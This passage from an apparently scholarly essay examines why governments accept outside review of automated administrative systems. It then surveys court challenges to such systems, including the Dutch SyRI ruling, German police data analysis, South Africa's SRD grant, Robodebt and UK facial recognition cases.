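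Whittington describes three obstacles that a friendly court can remove. In a federal system, opponents may control state governments that national leaders cannot command. Entrenched interests may protect an old law from repeal, and a governing party may be too divided for its leaders to risk forcing a vote. The American record fits the argument about federalism especially well. By Whittington's count, more than 1,100 of the Supreme Court's rulings had gone against state or local measures by 2005, compared with just over 150 against federal ones. The ratio exaggerates the difference in treatment because there are many more state and local laws to strike down, but it shows that judicial review has mostly constrained state and local governments rather than national politicians.

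A friendly court does not always do what leaders hope. When George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he indicated which provisions he hoped the Supreme Court would strike down, but the Court upheld most of the law. Whittington also says the historical cases cannot show how much of the Court's activity this theory explains.

The theory does help explain why politicians tolerate rulings they dislike. Whittington's earlier article, *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, points out that a legislature can rarely punish a court for only one decision, because cutting its budget or adding judges affects every later case. A legislature will therefore attack the court only if D > U + C, where D is the harm from all the rulings it dislikes, U is the benefit of those it welcomes and C is the political damage from the attack. A government might lose an important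 case about its welfare software and still leave the court alone because it expects the same judges to help it against a rebellious region next year.

Whittington also discusses the political scientist James Rogers's argument that courts supply information. Legislators must predict a law's effects, while judges see how it has affected the people in front of them. The early Supreme Court heard a series of disputes in which Congress seemed to have granted the same western land to different people in different statutes. The judges upheld the earlier grants, in effect correcting mistakes that Congress had no wish to defend. Ministers can likewise be unaware of what their departments' software does. A reviewer who had reported in the summer of 2025 that HMRC was dropping its payroll check would have helped them. But a minister can get the same information from an internal auditor who reports in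 private, so the argument is stronger for review in general than for external review.

### Freedom of information laws

Freedom of information laws resemble the scrutiny of automated systems more closely than constitutional courts do. They let anyone request government records without giving a reason and oblige officials to reply. They are also a form of complaint-driven oversight, which spares legislators the work of looking for problems themselves.

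Officials have rarely welcomed freedom of information laws. Berliner (2012), in *Institutionalizing Transparency*, notes that all 27 federal agencies and departments that testified to Congress about the US bill in 1965 opposed it. Tony Blair, whose government passed the British law in 2000, later called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" for doing so. Yet more than 80 countries had such laws by 2012.

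Berliner thinks political uncertainty explains much of why governments pass freedom of information laws. A governing party that may soon lose office can pass such a law and later use it to watch its successors. In 2003, Bulgarian opposition members of parliament requested a government contract with Microsoft, and in 2005 South Africa's opposition Democratic Alliance asked the state oil company for records about alleged secret donations to the ruling party. A party under pressure may also pass a law to win votes, since voters have more reason to trust a legal right than a promise of openness.

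To test the argument, Berliner followed countries from 1990 to 2008, leaving out Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each of the 2,033 observations is one country in one year, and a country leaves the data once it has passed a law. The model estimates how the chance of passing one depends on two measures of competition: how often the party in power changed over the previous five years, and how far the largest opposition party's vote share had risen above its recent average. It also accounts for factors such as the level of democracy, a recent transition to democracy, income, corruption, foreign aid and how many neighbouring countries had passed a law.

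The estimated chance of passing a law rose with both measures. With everything else at its 2008 average, the chance was about 5% if the party in power had not changed in five years, 8% after one change, 14% after two and 23% after three. (The model gives 34% after four, but only one observation had that many.) If the opposition's share of the vote was 20 percentage points above its recent average, the chance rose from 5% to 11%, although only about one observation in twenty had a rise that large. By comparison, a country with the highest possible democracy score had a chance of only about 10%. Berliner published a version of this study in the *Journal of Politics* as *The political origins of transparency* (2014).

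Pressure from campaigners is an alternative explanation. Berliner found no clear effect from the number of international non-governmental organisations, including campaign groups, with members in a country. But most of these organisations have nothing to do with access to records, so their number is a poor test of whether campaigning works. Countries were also more likely to pass a law when their neighbours and their partners in international organisations had done so, which suggests that some governments were copying others.

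South Korea best fits the idea that governments accept binding review as protection in case they lose power. President Kim Young-sam's party controlled both the presidency and parliament after the 1992 election, and a freedom of information bill made slow progress. The party lost its parliamentary majority in April 1996. The law passed that December, a year before the party also lost the presidency. Nigeria fits less clearly. Campaigners produced a first draft in 1994, and President Obasanjo refused to sign a bill in 2007. President Jonathan signed one in May 2011, shortly after an unusually fair election in which the main opposition candidate took about 32% of the vote. Berliner thinks the government had noticed a serious rival. But Jonathan had just won with 58%, so he had little immediate need for that protection.

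Britain's Freedom of Information Act fits insurance theory poorly. Labour promised it in the 1997 campaign, while still in opposition, but passed it three years later, when it held a huge majority. The Act did not come fully into effect until 2005. The theory also assumes that politicians can foresee the problems review will cause them, and Blair's regret suggests that he did not.

It is hard to tell from national data whether a government wants insurance or votes, because both motives grow stronger as elections become more competitive. Berliner and Erlich tried to separate the two in *Competing for transparency* (2015), using the dates on which Mexico's 31 states and its Federal District adopted access to information laws. The states held elections at different times, and new governors took office some time after winning, so the exact date of a law can reveal something about its purpose.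 A governor whose party has lost an election but who is still in office can no longer be trying to win that election. Berliner and Erlich found that more competitive states passed their laws sooner, even after accounting for the party in power, corruption and the strength of civil society, and they found most support for the insurance motive. The states share a national constitution and recent history, so comparing them is more convincing than comparing South Korea with Nigeria.

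These studies explain when governments pass laws, but not when their departments obey them. Angola passed a law and never put it into practice. Zimbabwe used its Access to Information and Privacy Act to control the media and harass journalists. Such laws are also worthless as insurance, since a party that loses office cannot get records from a system that does not work. If insurance is the motive, governments that fear losing office should pass stronger laws than governments that want to please foreign lenders. We would learn more about whether governments submit to review by testing this than by looking at when laws were passed.

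### Why a paper commitment holds

A party that accepts review as insurance against losing office needs to know that the review will still bind whoever governs next. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that legal scholars have mostly skipped this difficulty. They explain that a constitution binds politicians because courts enforce it, but this leaves unexplained why politicians obey courts. Levinson quotes Stephenson's question of why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

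James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He hoped to protect them indirectly, by giving power to people whose interests would lead them to defend constitutional values. According to Levinson, this works only if those people want the right things and the arrangement that gives them power is itself hard to change. Madison did not explain how the Constitution would meet either condition. Levinson argues that political arrangements can become entrenched, and that institutions and procedures do so more readily than particular policies.

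Putting a law in a constitution does little to ensure that it is enforced. The US Constitution once banned alcohol, but Landes and Posner point out that enforcing the ban took a huge effort by police and courts, which Congress would have had to fund every year. Congress would not pay for enough judges, prosecutors and customs inspectors, and the ban lasted 13 years. An external reviewer who depends on an annual budget has the same weakness.

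Freedom of information laws have proved more durable. Berliner reported in 2012 that no country had ever revoked one. Once a law is in force, agencies appoint information officers and develop routines for answering requests, so ministers no longer make most decisions about disclosure. Journalists, campaigners, businesses and opposition parties come to rely on the law and will fight to keep it. When South Africa's government promoted a secrecy bill that would have weakened its law, opposition at home and abroad at least slowed the bill. In Argentina, by contrast, the Senate blocked an access to information law once the parties had recovered from the crisis of 2002. That left only a presidential decree, which any later president could cancel.

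Even a weak law can create supporters. Berliner traces Pakistan's 2002 law partly to the conditions of an international loan. Most agencies ignored the law, but in 2008 a campaign group used it to ask how much the government was paying lawyers in the Supreme Court. The request was refused, and newspaper coverage of the refusal helped force a partial answer.

### Who would accept scrutiny of automated systems

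Insurance theory predicts that governments facing close elections will be more willing than dominant ones to let outsiders examine their software, but the effect should depend on what the software does. A party that loses office has good reason to fear a watchlist, a police surveillance system or a program that selects people for tax audits, because its successors could use any of these against it. It has much less to fear from a Child Benefit search, which mostly harms people who are not politicians. In the two-party example, if the yearly loss out of office were 1 instead of 6, a party that governed half the time could expect +1.5 a year without review, so it would refuse review. Politicians may therefore feel the least need for insurance against the systems that wrongly stop payments to the most families.

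An opposition party might want a right to information because details of wrongly suspended payments can help it embarrass ministers, even if none of its own members lost money. It may be less keen on a reviewer who can switch a system off, because it will want the savings when it returns to office. Governments may therefore accept registers and disclosure duties more readily than binding orders.

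Whittington's theory suggests that national leaders will be most willing to accept outside review of somebody else's systems, such as those of a local council, a regional police force or a previous government. They may also support a reviewer who can tell them what a distant agency is doing. The argument about durable laws suggests that governments will more readily accept binding review of benefits whose recipients are well organised. Pensioners, for example, vote in large numbers and have lobby groups, so a government that wants their support has a reason to give them a right they can enforce in court. People whom a system flags as possible cheats have no such lobby, and few politicians want to be seen defending them.

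All of these predictions concern politicians. The managers who run a data match keep their jobs when the government changes, and they will never be in opposition and need their successors' records. They bear the burdens of review under every government, without the protection it offers politicians who lose office. Ministers may have sound reasons to pass a law that opens automated systems to outsiders, but the officials who have to carry it out will still have most of their old reasons to resist.

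## How courts review the legislation behind an automated system

A public body usually needs a law authorising its automated system, such as a statute that lets it link data or regulations in which a minister sets out how the system will work. If a court finds that law invalid, it can stop the whole system, whereas overturning a decision about one family leaves the system running for everyone else.

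### Forms of review

Some countries review a law before it takes effect. France's Constitutional Council can strike out part of a bill before the president signs it, while the Dutch Council of State only gives advice. Early review can prevent harm, but nobody yet knows how often the automated system will be wrong. Later review can use evidence of how the system has worked, but by then some people have usually lost money or privacy.

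Countries also differ in which judges may review legislation. In the US, any court can refuse to apply a law it finds unconstitutional. A German judge who thinks a statute is unconstitutional must refer it to a constitutional court. South Africa's High Court can declare an Act of Parliament invalid, but the order has no force until the Constitutional Court confirms it. In March 2026, for example, three judges ruled that Parliament could not leave the finance minister to change the rate of value-added tax. They suspended the ruling for 24 months to let Parliament amend the law, according to Moonstone's *High Court*. An order declaring a minister's regulations invalid does not need the Constitutional Court's confirmation.

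The effect of a ruling also varies between countries. Germany's Constitutional Court can void a statute at once or leave it in force for a limited time. British judges can quash regulations, but under the Human Rights Act 1998 they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights. The Act stays in force until Parliament changes it.

### The usual test

When a law interferes with a right such as privacy, European courts generally examine its legal basis, aim, necessity, proportionality and safeguards. HMRC's Child Benefit search can illustrate these steps, although no court has reviewed the search this way.

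The legal basis must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use their data. The aim must be legitimate, and saving public money by reducing fraud normally is. The measure must also be necessary, which means that it meets a real need and that no less intrusive measure would work as well. HMRC would struggle to show necessity for the claimants whom a payroll check would have cleared, because it could have left them alone without weakening fraud control much. To assess proportionality, courts weigh the gain against the harm, so even the least intrusive effective search could fail if it stopped payments to too many entitled families. Safeguards include independent approval, notice to the people affected and a way to correct mistakes. Courts often consider safeguards as part of proportionality instead of as a separate step.

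### SyRI

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Agencies such as a municipality and the tax authority asked the social affairs minister to run a project. An intermediary replaced names with codes and linked the agencies' files. People received points for each risk indicator they matched, with more points for rarer indicators, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. Government analysts reviewed the hits and issued risk reports, which agencies could use to start an investigation. The State gave a few examples of indicators, such as owning several garages and vehicles, but kept the full list secret. It used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

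The Dutch constitution bars judges from testing Acts of Parliament against it, but Articles 93 and 94 require them to set aside laws that conflict with certain treaties. The Hague District Court, an ordinary trial court, could therefore test the SyRI legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It found that the legislation breached the Convention (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

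The judges left open whether the legal basis was clear enough. They accepted the law's aim and the need for it, citing an undisputed €153 million in social security fraud, and did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They found the law disproportionate because it contained too few safeguards. Outsiders could not check the indicators, the scoring or how officials had validated them, so the judges could not tell whether SyRI was biased against poor people or immigrants. The State did not have to tell people that it held a risk report on them. No independent body decided beforehand whether a project needed all its data, and the steering group that advised on projects was made up of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

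The judges held that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the organisations that had sued or on the people they represented. They refused to order the State to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. They also rejected the claims of two individuals who could not show that SyRI had processed their data. Few individuals could have shown this, because the State did not have to tell people that their data had been processed, so the case depended on organisations with the right to sue on behalf of others.

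The State lost, but the case did not reveal to anyone outside government how accurate SyRI was. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the system, "or at least" the lack of other safeguards to compensate. This suggests that a legislature could keep a fraud model secret from the public if it gave an independent reviewer access.

### Police data analysis in Germany

The German Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023 concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, built on software from the American company Palantir, to search separate police databases together and find links between people. They did so about 14,000 times a year. Hamburg had a similar law but had not used it.

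The judges accepted that automated analysis could serve a legitimate aim and be suitable and necessary. But they held that it was an intrusion on top of collecting the data, because linking records can reveal things that no single record shows. The more kinds of data the police may combine, and the more freely they may analyse it, the stronger the justification they need. Both laws allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had emerged, with few limits on data or method. A witness or a crime victim could therefore come under suspicion because of a chance connection.

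The judges voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. Because they examined what the laws permitted, they could rule on Hamburg's before it had harmed anyone. They also said legislators could either limit the data and methods or reserve broad analysis for specific threats to important interests such as life and liberty.

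### South Africa's online grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults under 60 with little or no income. People could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and asked their banks how much money had come in. It rejected those who had received more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a gift or belonged to a relative who shared the account. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.

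Twala (2025) records in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules made the process online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop to the digital process. But the new rules also lowered the income limit, so the digital process was probably not the only cause.

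Judge Twala asked whether the rules were reasonable and whether the chosen means were rationally connected to their purpose, rather than going through the European steps. This test does not require the government to choose the best means, but the rules still failed it. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as a "blunt instrument". Twala found that the government was using these barriers to keep spending down. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

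The order of 23 January 2025 required SASSA to accept applications at its offices and to accept new evidence on appeal. It struck down both automated checks and limited "income" to money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments. It also declared the R370 grant and the R624 limit unconstitutional, but left the government to propose new amounts within four months.

The government appealed, which normally suspends an order under South African law. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, Treasury's barrister said complying could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. SASSA's barrister said that having people handle some 15 million people's cases would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people too poor to own a phone could not get help at an office. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme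 Court of Appeal*, the campaigners cited a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence that most appeals lack merit when applicants are not allowed to submit proof that a record is out of date.

On 25 November 2026, 22 months after Twala's ruling, the appeal judges had still not given their decision. By then the case was also delaying a permanent income support policy, because Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

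The government has a strong financial reason to resist. At R370 a month, paying 8.5 million people costs about R38 billion a year, and paying all 18.3 million who are eligible would cost about R81 billion. Twala's order combined fairly cheap corrections, such as accepting new evidence, with much more expensive ones, and the appeal has delayed both.

### How legislatures respond to a loss

A government that loses in court can ask the legislature to change the law. The classic example is the Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the Authority from completing the dam because it would destroy the habitat of an endangered fish, the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee that could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam was a poor investment even though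 it was almost finished. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a provision attached to a spending bill, and the Authority closed the dam's gates that November.

The Supreme Court had enforced an ordinary Act of Congress, so Congress could reverse the result with another. A ruling based on a constitution or a treaty is harder to override, and the German and Dutch legislatures responded to such rulings by adding safeguards. Hesse rewrote its law in the summer of 2023 and set different conditions for different kinds of analysis. Bavaria passed its own law for Palantir-based software in 2024, and the civil rights group GFF challenged it in July 2025. The 2023 judgment restricted police analysis, but other states could also use it as a guide to drafting a law that might survive review.

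The Dutch government did not appeal the SyRI ruling, which left in place a separate provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. Parliament then passed a broader data-sharing law, which took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law covers four existing partnerships in care and security, mainly to fight organised crime and money laundering, so it does not directly replace SyRI. Its opponents still included the FNV trade union and the national council for benefit clients, which had both joined the SyRI case. Some people called it the "Big Brother" law, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

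Unlike the SyRI law, the new law requires agencies to notify people when they exchange their data, with some exceptions. The duty's value will depend on how often agencies use those exceptions. Review before enactment also changed the law. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS) deel 1* describes substantial amendments and further advice from the privacy regulator and the Council of State.

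Practice changed more slowly. The steering group that had advised on SyRI projects continued to exist. *Naamswijziging en nieuwe koers Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2025), a memo to the minister, set out a new name for the group and an end to its neighbourhood-based approach only in February 2025. The memo refers to three recent studies of the group's work, so the court ruling may not have been the main reason for these changes. The ruling still helps claimants in other cases. Privacy First (2026), one of the organisations that won the SyRI case, cited it in July when asking a court to test a different Dutch surveillance law against European rights.

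### Does public choice support stricter review?

Public choice theory may seem to support stricter review of legislation. If legislatures favour well-organised groups, such as airlines, over scattered ones, such as parents, judges could correct the bias.

Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, argues that it does not, for three reasons. To say that a group has too much influence, a judge must already have a view of how much it deserves, and that view is open to dispute. Interest groups also influence litigation, and would put more effort into it if judges became more powerful. Finally, making laws harder to pass can help organised groups, which are best able to make the extra effort, and can delay laws that benefit the general public. Frank Cross developed the second point in *The Judiciary and Public Choice* (1999). Groups that often go to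 court can choose which cases to fight and settle those likely to set a precedent that hurts them, while a person who sues once cares mainly about their own case.

Fox and Stephenson (2010), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure*, study how judicial review changes what leaders propose. In their model, only competent leaders know when a bold policy is justified, but incompetent leaders may choose one anyway to look competent.

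Suppose a large automated fraud search is the right policy 30% of the time, and voters think 40% of ministers are competent. If voters expect incompetent ministers not to launch a search, they will assume that any minister who launches one is competent, and that a minister who doesn't has only a 32% chance of being competent. An incompetent minister who launches a search anyway raises their reputation from 32% to 100%, but cuts the chance of the right policy from 70% to 30%. If the chance of re-election equals reputation, the minister will launch the search unless they give good policy at least 63% of the weight in their decision and re-election the rest.

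Suppose a court blocks half of the unjustified searches and none of the justified ones. A bluff then leads to the right policy 65% of the time, so the minister gives up much less by bluffing. Fox and Stephenson call this the bailout effect. But a defeat in court also exposes the minister as incompetent, which reduces the average reputation from bluffing to 65%. They call the influence of rulings on public opinion the legitimation effect. With both effects, the minister will bluff unless good policy gets at least 87% of the weight. In this example, review makes bluffing more attractive overall.

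Fox and Stephenson find that other assumptions can reverse that result, so that review benefits voters. In their model, a rational judge should defer to leaders if bluffing is rare, forbid the whole type of policy if it is very common, and rely on their own judgement in between. More competent judges can sometimes make review less desirable. The model leaves out biased judges, so it does not address Cross's argument.

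A court can make the government reveal how a system works without choosing the policy, which is the best reply to these objections. The Hague judges did not have to decide how strict fraud control should be to conclude that nobody outside government could check SyRI. One successful case can also protect millions of people who could never match a lobby's spending, as long as one organisation is willing to sue. But well-funded groups can use the courts too, and a software supplier might sue to keep its model secret, so court review reduces Elhauge's second problem without removing it.

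Disclosure also changes an assumption behind the bluff, because voters in Fox and Stephenson's basic model do not learn before the election whether the policy worked. Suppose the law required ministers to publish error rates, and this exposed half of the unjustified searches without stopping them. A minister would risk the same damage to their reputation without being rescued from the bad policy, and would bluff only if they gave good policy less than about 45% of the weight. This supports strict review of secrecy and missing safeguards, but gives much less support to the part of Twala's order on the size of the grant, where the judge had to assess a budget as well as a system.

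## How courts review automated administrative decisions

A claimant can also argue that officials broke the law when they adopted an automated system or used it on someone, without challenging the legislation itself. In England, claimants do this through judicial review in the High Court. Such cases are rare. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, more than five years passed between a 2020 judgment on facial recognition and the next time the courts discussed AI in public decision-making.

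### Bringing a claim

The next case began on 23 February 2024, when live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records each step of the case.

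Someone who seeks judicial review normally needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaign groups can often show. Fewer people can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act, because the claimant must be a victim of the breach. The police accepted that both claimants were victims, although Carlo complained about the cameras' effect on people like her who attend protests.

Claimants must file promptly, and within three months of the grounds for the claim arising, unless a judge allows longer. The police use these cameras openly, so Thompson could quickly find out why they had stopped him. But a parent whose Child Benefit stops may need to make a freedom of information request to learn how the data match works, and public bodies have 20 working days to answer, which is nearly a third of the three months. After the claim is filed, it can go ahead only if a judge decides it is arguable,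 and the loser usually pays the winner's costs.

Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides in a judicial review do not normally have to exchange all their relevant documents. Instead, the public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to volunteer the information the court needs. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) quotes an earlier judgment that calls this a "very high duty on central government". But a body can disclose only what it knows, so if it has never measured how often its system is wrong, it can satisfy the duty without giving the court an error rate.

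### Acting without legal power

The simplest ground for challenging an automated decision is that the law did not allow the public body to do what it did. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2015 and 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the scheme took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The software would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

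Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court of Australia. In November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid, because averaged income alone could not establish that she owed anything. The court did not need to know how often averaging gave the wrong answer, since every debt based on averaging alone had the same legal flaw. The judge in a later class action said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

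Claimants can use this ground only when the system does something the law forbids. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition and to write a policy for it, but argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras, so it did not count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Unfair procedure

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away someone's property without due process, and property can include a secure job or an entitlement to benefits. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

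Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its method secret, so the teachers had no way to check their scores. The district also would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's data, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

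In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He rejected their claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the constitutional test of rationality lets governments use imprecise tools. He also thought that SAS could keep its trade secrets, since a court could stop the district from dismissing teachers based on scores they could not check. The district settled that October and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

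In *K.W. v Armstrong*, an Idaho case, the court looked more closely at how a system worked. The state had introduced a formula that cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, and had not properly explained the cuts. In 2016 another federal judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. One of the claimants' lawyers, Richard Eppink, later said the state had thrown out about two thirds of its records before building the formula because they contained so many errors. American procedure helped the claimants by letting them demand documents, question the state's witnesses and sue on behalf of everyone whose budget the formula set. Because they sued for everyone affected, evidence about the formula as a whole was plainly relevant.

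### Failure to check for bias

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal established that a public body may have to test software for bias before anyone proves that it is biased. Police cameras in Cardiff had scanned Ed Bridges's face twice, once at a protest. He relied partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper thought to how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes. The Law Gazette reported that the judges found the force had breached this duty on both occasions and was still breaching it.

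Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the civil liberties group Liberty, stresses in a presentation on *Bridges v South Wales Police* that public bodies cannot use a lack of evidence as a defence. The court did not find that the force's software misidentified women or ethnic minorities more often, but the force did not know whether it did, because the manufacturer had not shared the relevant information and the force had not tested the software properly.

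Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying dilemma as whether the government or the person affected should have to test for and prove discrimination. *Bridges* puts the burden of testing on the government. This is a large advantage for claimants, who seldom have access to the software. The duty's weakness is that it concerns process and does not require a fair outcome. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, reports that the judges said process still matters because it tends to produce better decisions and helps make public authorities accountable to the public.

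The ruling led the South Wales and London forces to have the National Physical Laboratory test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the police intended to use. At more permissive settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The public would probably not have learned this without the case.

The Court of Appeal also found that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The London policy that Thompson and Carlo challenged was much more detailed. It allowed the cameras in only three kinds of operation. One was a search in a crime hotspot, which the policy defined as an area in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for the rate at which crime was rising. Officers also had to assess in writing whether each deployment was proportionate.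 Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy in April 2026, partly because of these differences. Thompson said he intended to appeal, according to the news report *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*.

The police won on narrow grounds. The claimants had not relied on the equality duty or argued that the cameras were disproportionate, and the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Other forces may still mistake the ruling for general approval.

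### Failure to inquire

In the 1970s the council in Tameside, near Manchester, was about to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives when an election changed its leadership. The new councillors decided to keep the grammar schools. The education secretary ordered them to carry out the old plan because he thought they had too little time to select pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to help. The council won in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Huq explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He had not taken reasonable steps, because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

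Huq argues in a December 2026 article that this duty should extend to software. An official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation should make reasonable inquiries about whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as about the facts of the case. How much they must find out would depend on the statute they are applying and how far they rely on the system.

The main obstacle is a 2014 ruling about the remains of King Richard III. The Plantagenet Alliance, a group of people who said they were related to him, argued that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The High Court held that public bodies should mainly decide for themselves what to look into. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The missing information must be so important that deciding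 without it is irrational.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq would keep the existing standard, arguing that what a rational official needs to know already depends on how they use the system.

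Suppose a department tested a risk score two years ago, on a different group of claimants, and found that one flag in five was wrong. Both approaches would probably let it use the score to decide whom to phone. If it used the score to stop payments, Huq could say that no rational official would do so without a newer test. But if a judge thought the old test was poor evidence, though just good enough for a reasonable official to rely on, the judge would have to uphold the decision under Huq's approach and could overturn it under Craig's. Judges may already be moving a little in Craig's direction. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary, when deciding to detain migrants, sometimes has a heavier duty of inquiry than lawyers had thought.

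HMRC's Child Benefit search would be a good test of Huq's argument, although no court has heard such a case. HMRC could say that it ran a pilot, which is more than many departments do to inquire into their systems. But the rollout covered a longer period and left out the payroll check, so the pilot gave HMRC little information about the system it later used. A claimant would still have to show that no reasonable tax authority could have relied on the pilot.

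The same question could soon arise over asylum decisions. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum cases and one that searches policy. An official who reads only a summary cannot tell what the software has left out, so they probably cannot be properly informed without knowing how often it omits something important. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that a council may also struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good they are.

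If courts accepted Huq's argument, public bodies would have a reason to measure their own errors. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether claimants could use the *Tameside* duty and the equality duty to challenge a body's failure to collect data on its administrative processes.

### Automated decisions and data protection law

Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation, which sets out safeguards for fully automated decisions and took effect in February 2026, gives people a more direct route than *Tameside*. The safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, presumably because someone who properly considers the case already provides much of the same protection. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.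 An official who simply approves every recommendation should therefore not count as meaningful involvement. But the person affected cannot see what the official did, and may have to go to court to find out whether the safeguards apply.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score for each person's likelihood of repaying a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's decision counted, the customer might have no right to an explanation from either company, since the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

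A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but it might help to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

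Both cases concerned companies, but the rules also apply to public bodies. Under the European approach, a department that stops payments to nearly everyone its software flags would struggle to argue that the officials who approve the letters really made the decisions. British courts can take rulings like these into account but need not follow them. Under Article 22C, a department may still be able to avoid the safeguards by adding a review stage.

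### What a court can order

A claimant who wins may get a quashing order, which cancels the decision. The judge can also order the body to do something, forbid it from doing something, or declare that it acted unlawfully. Courts rarely award damages. Bridges won a declaration, which did not itself require the police to turn off their cameras.

Winning the legal argument does not guarantee a remedy. Since 2015, English judges have generally had to refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. A department that failed to test its software could argue that an official would have rejected the claimant anyway. That argument is much weaker if the claimant can show she was entitled to the money.

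Since 2022, judges have also been able to delay a quashing order or limit its effect to the future. The chapter *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government* (2025) suggests that flexible remedies might help the government manage the legal risks of AI. A delay would be useful if a system both checks and pays benefits, because switching it off at once could leave many people without money. But people the system wrongly rejects would wait longer for redress.

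### Cases that end before judgment

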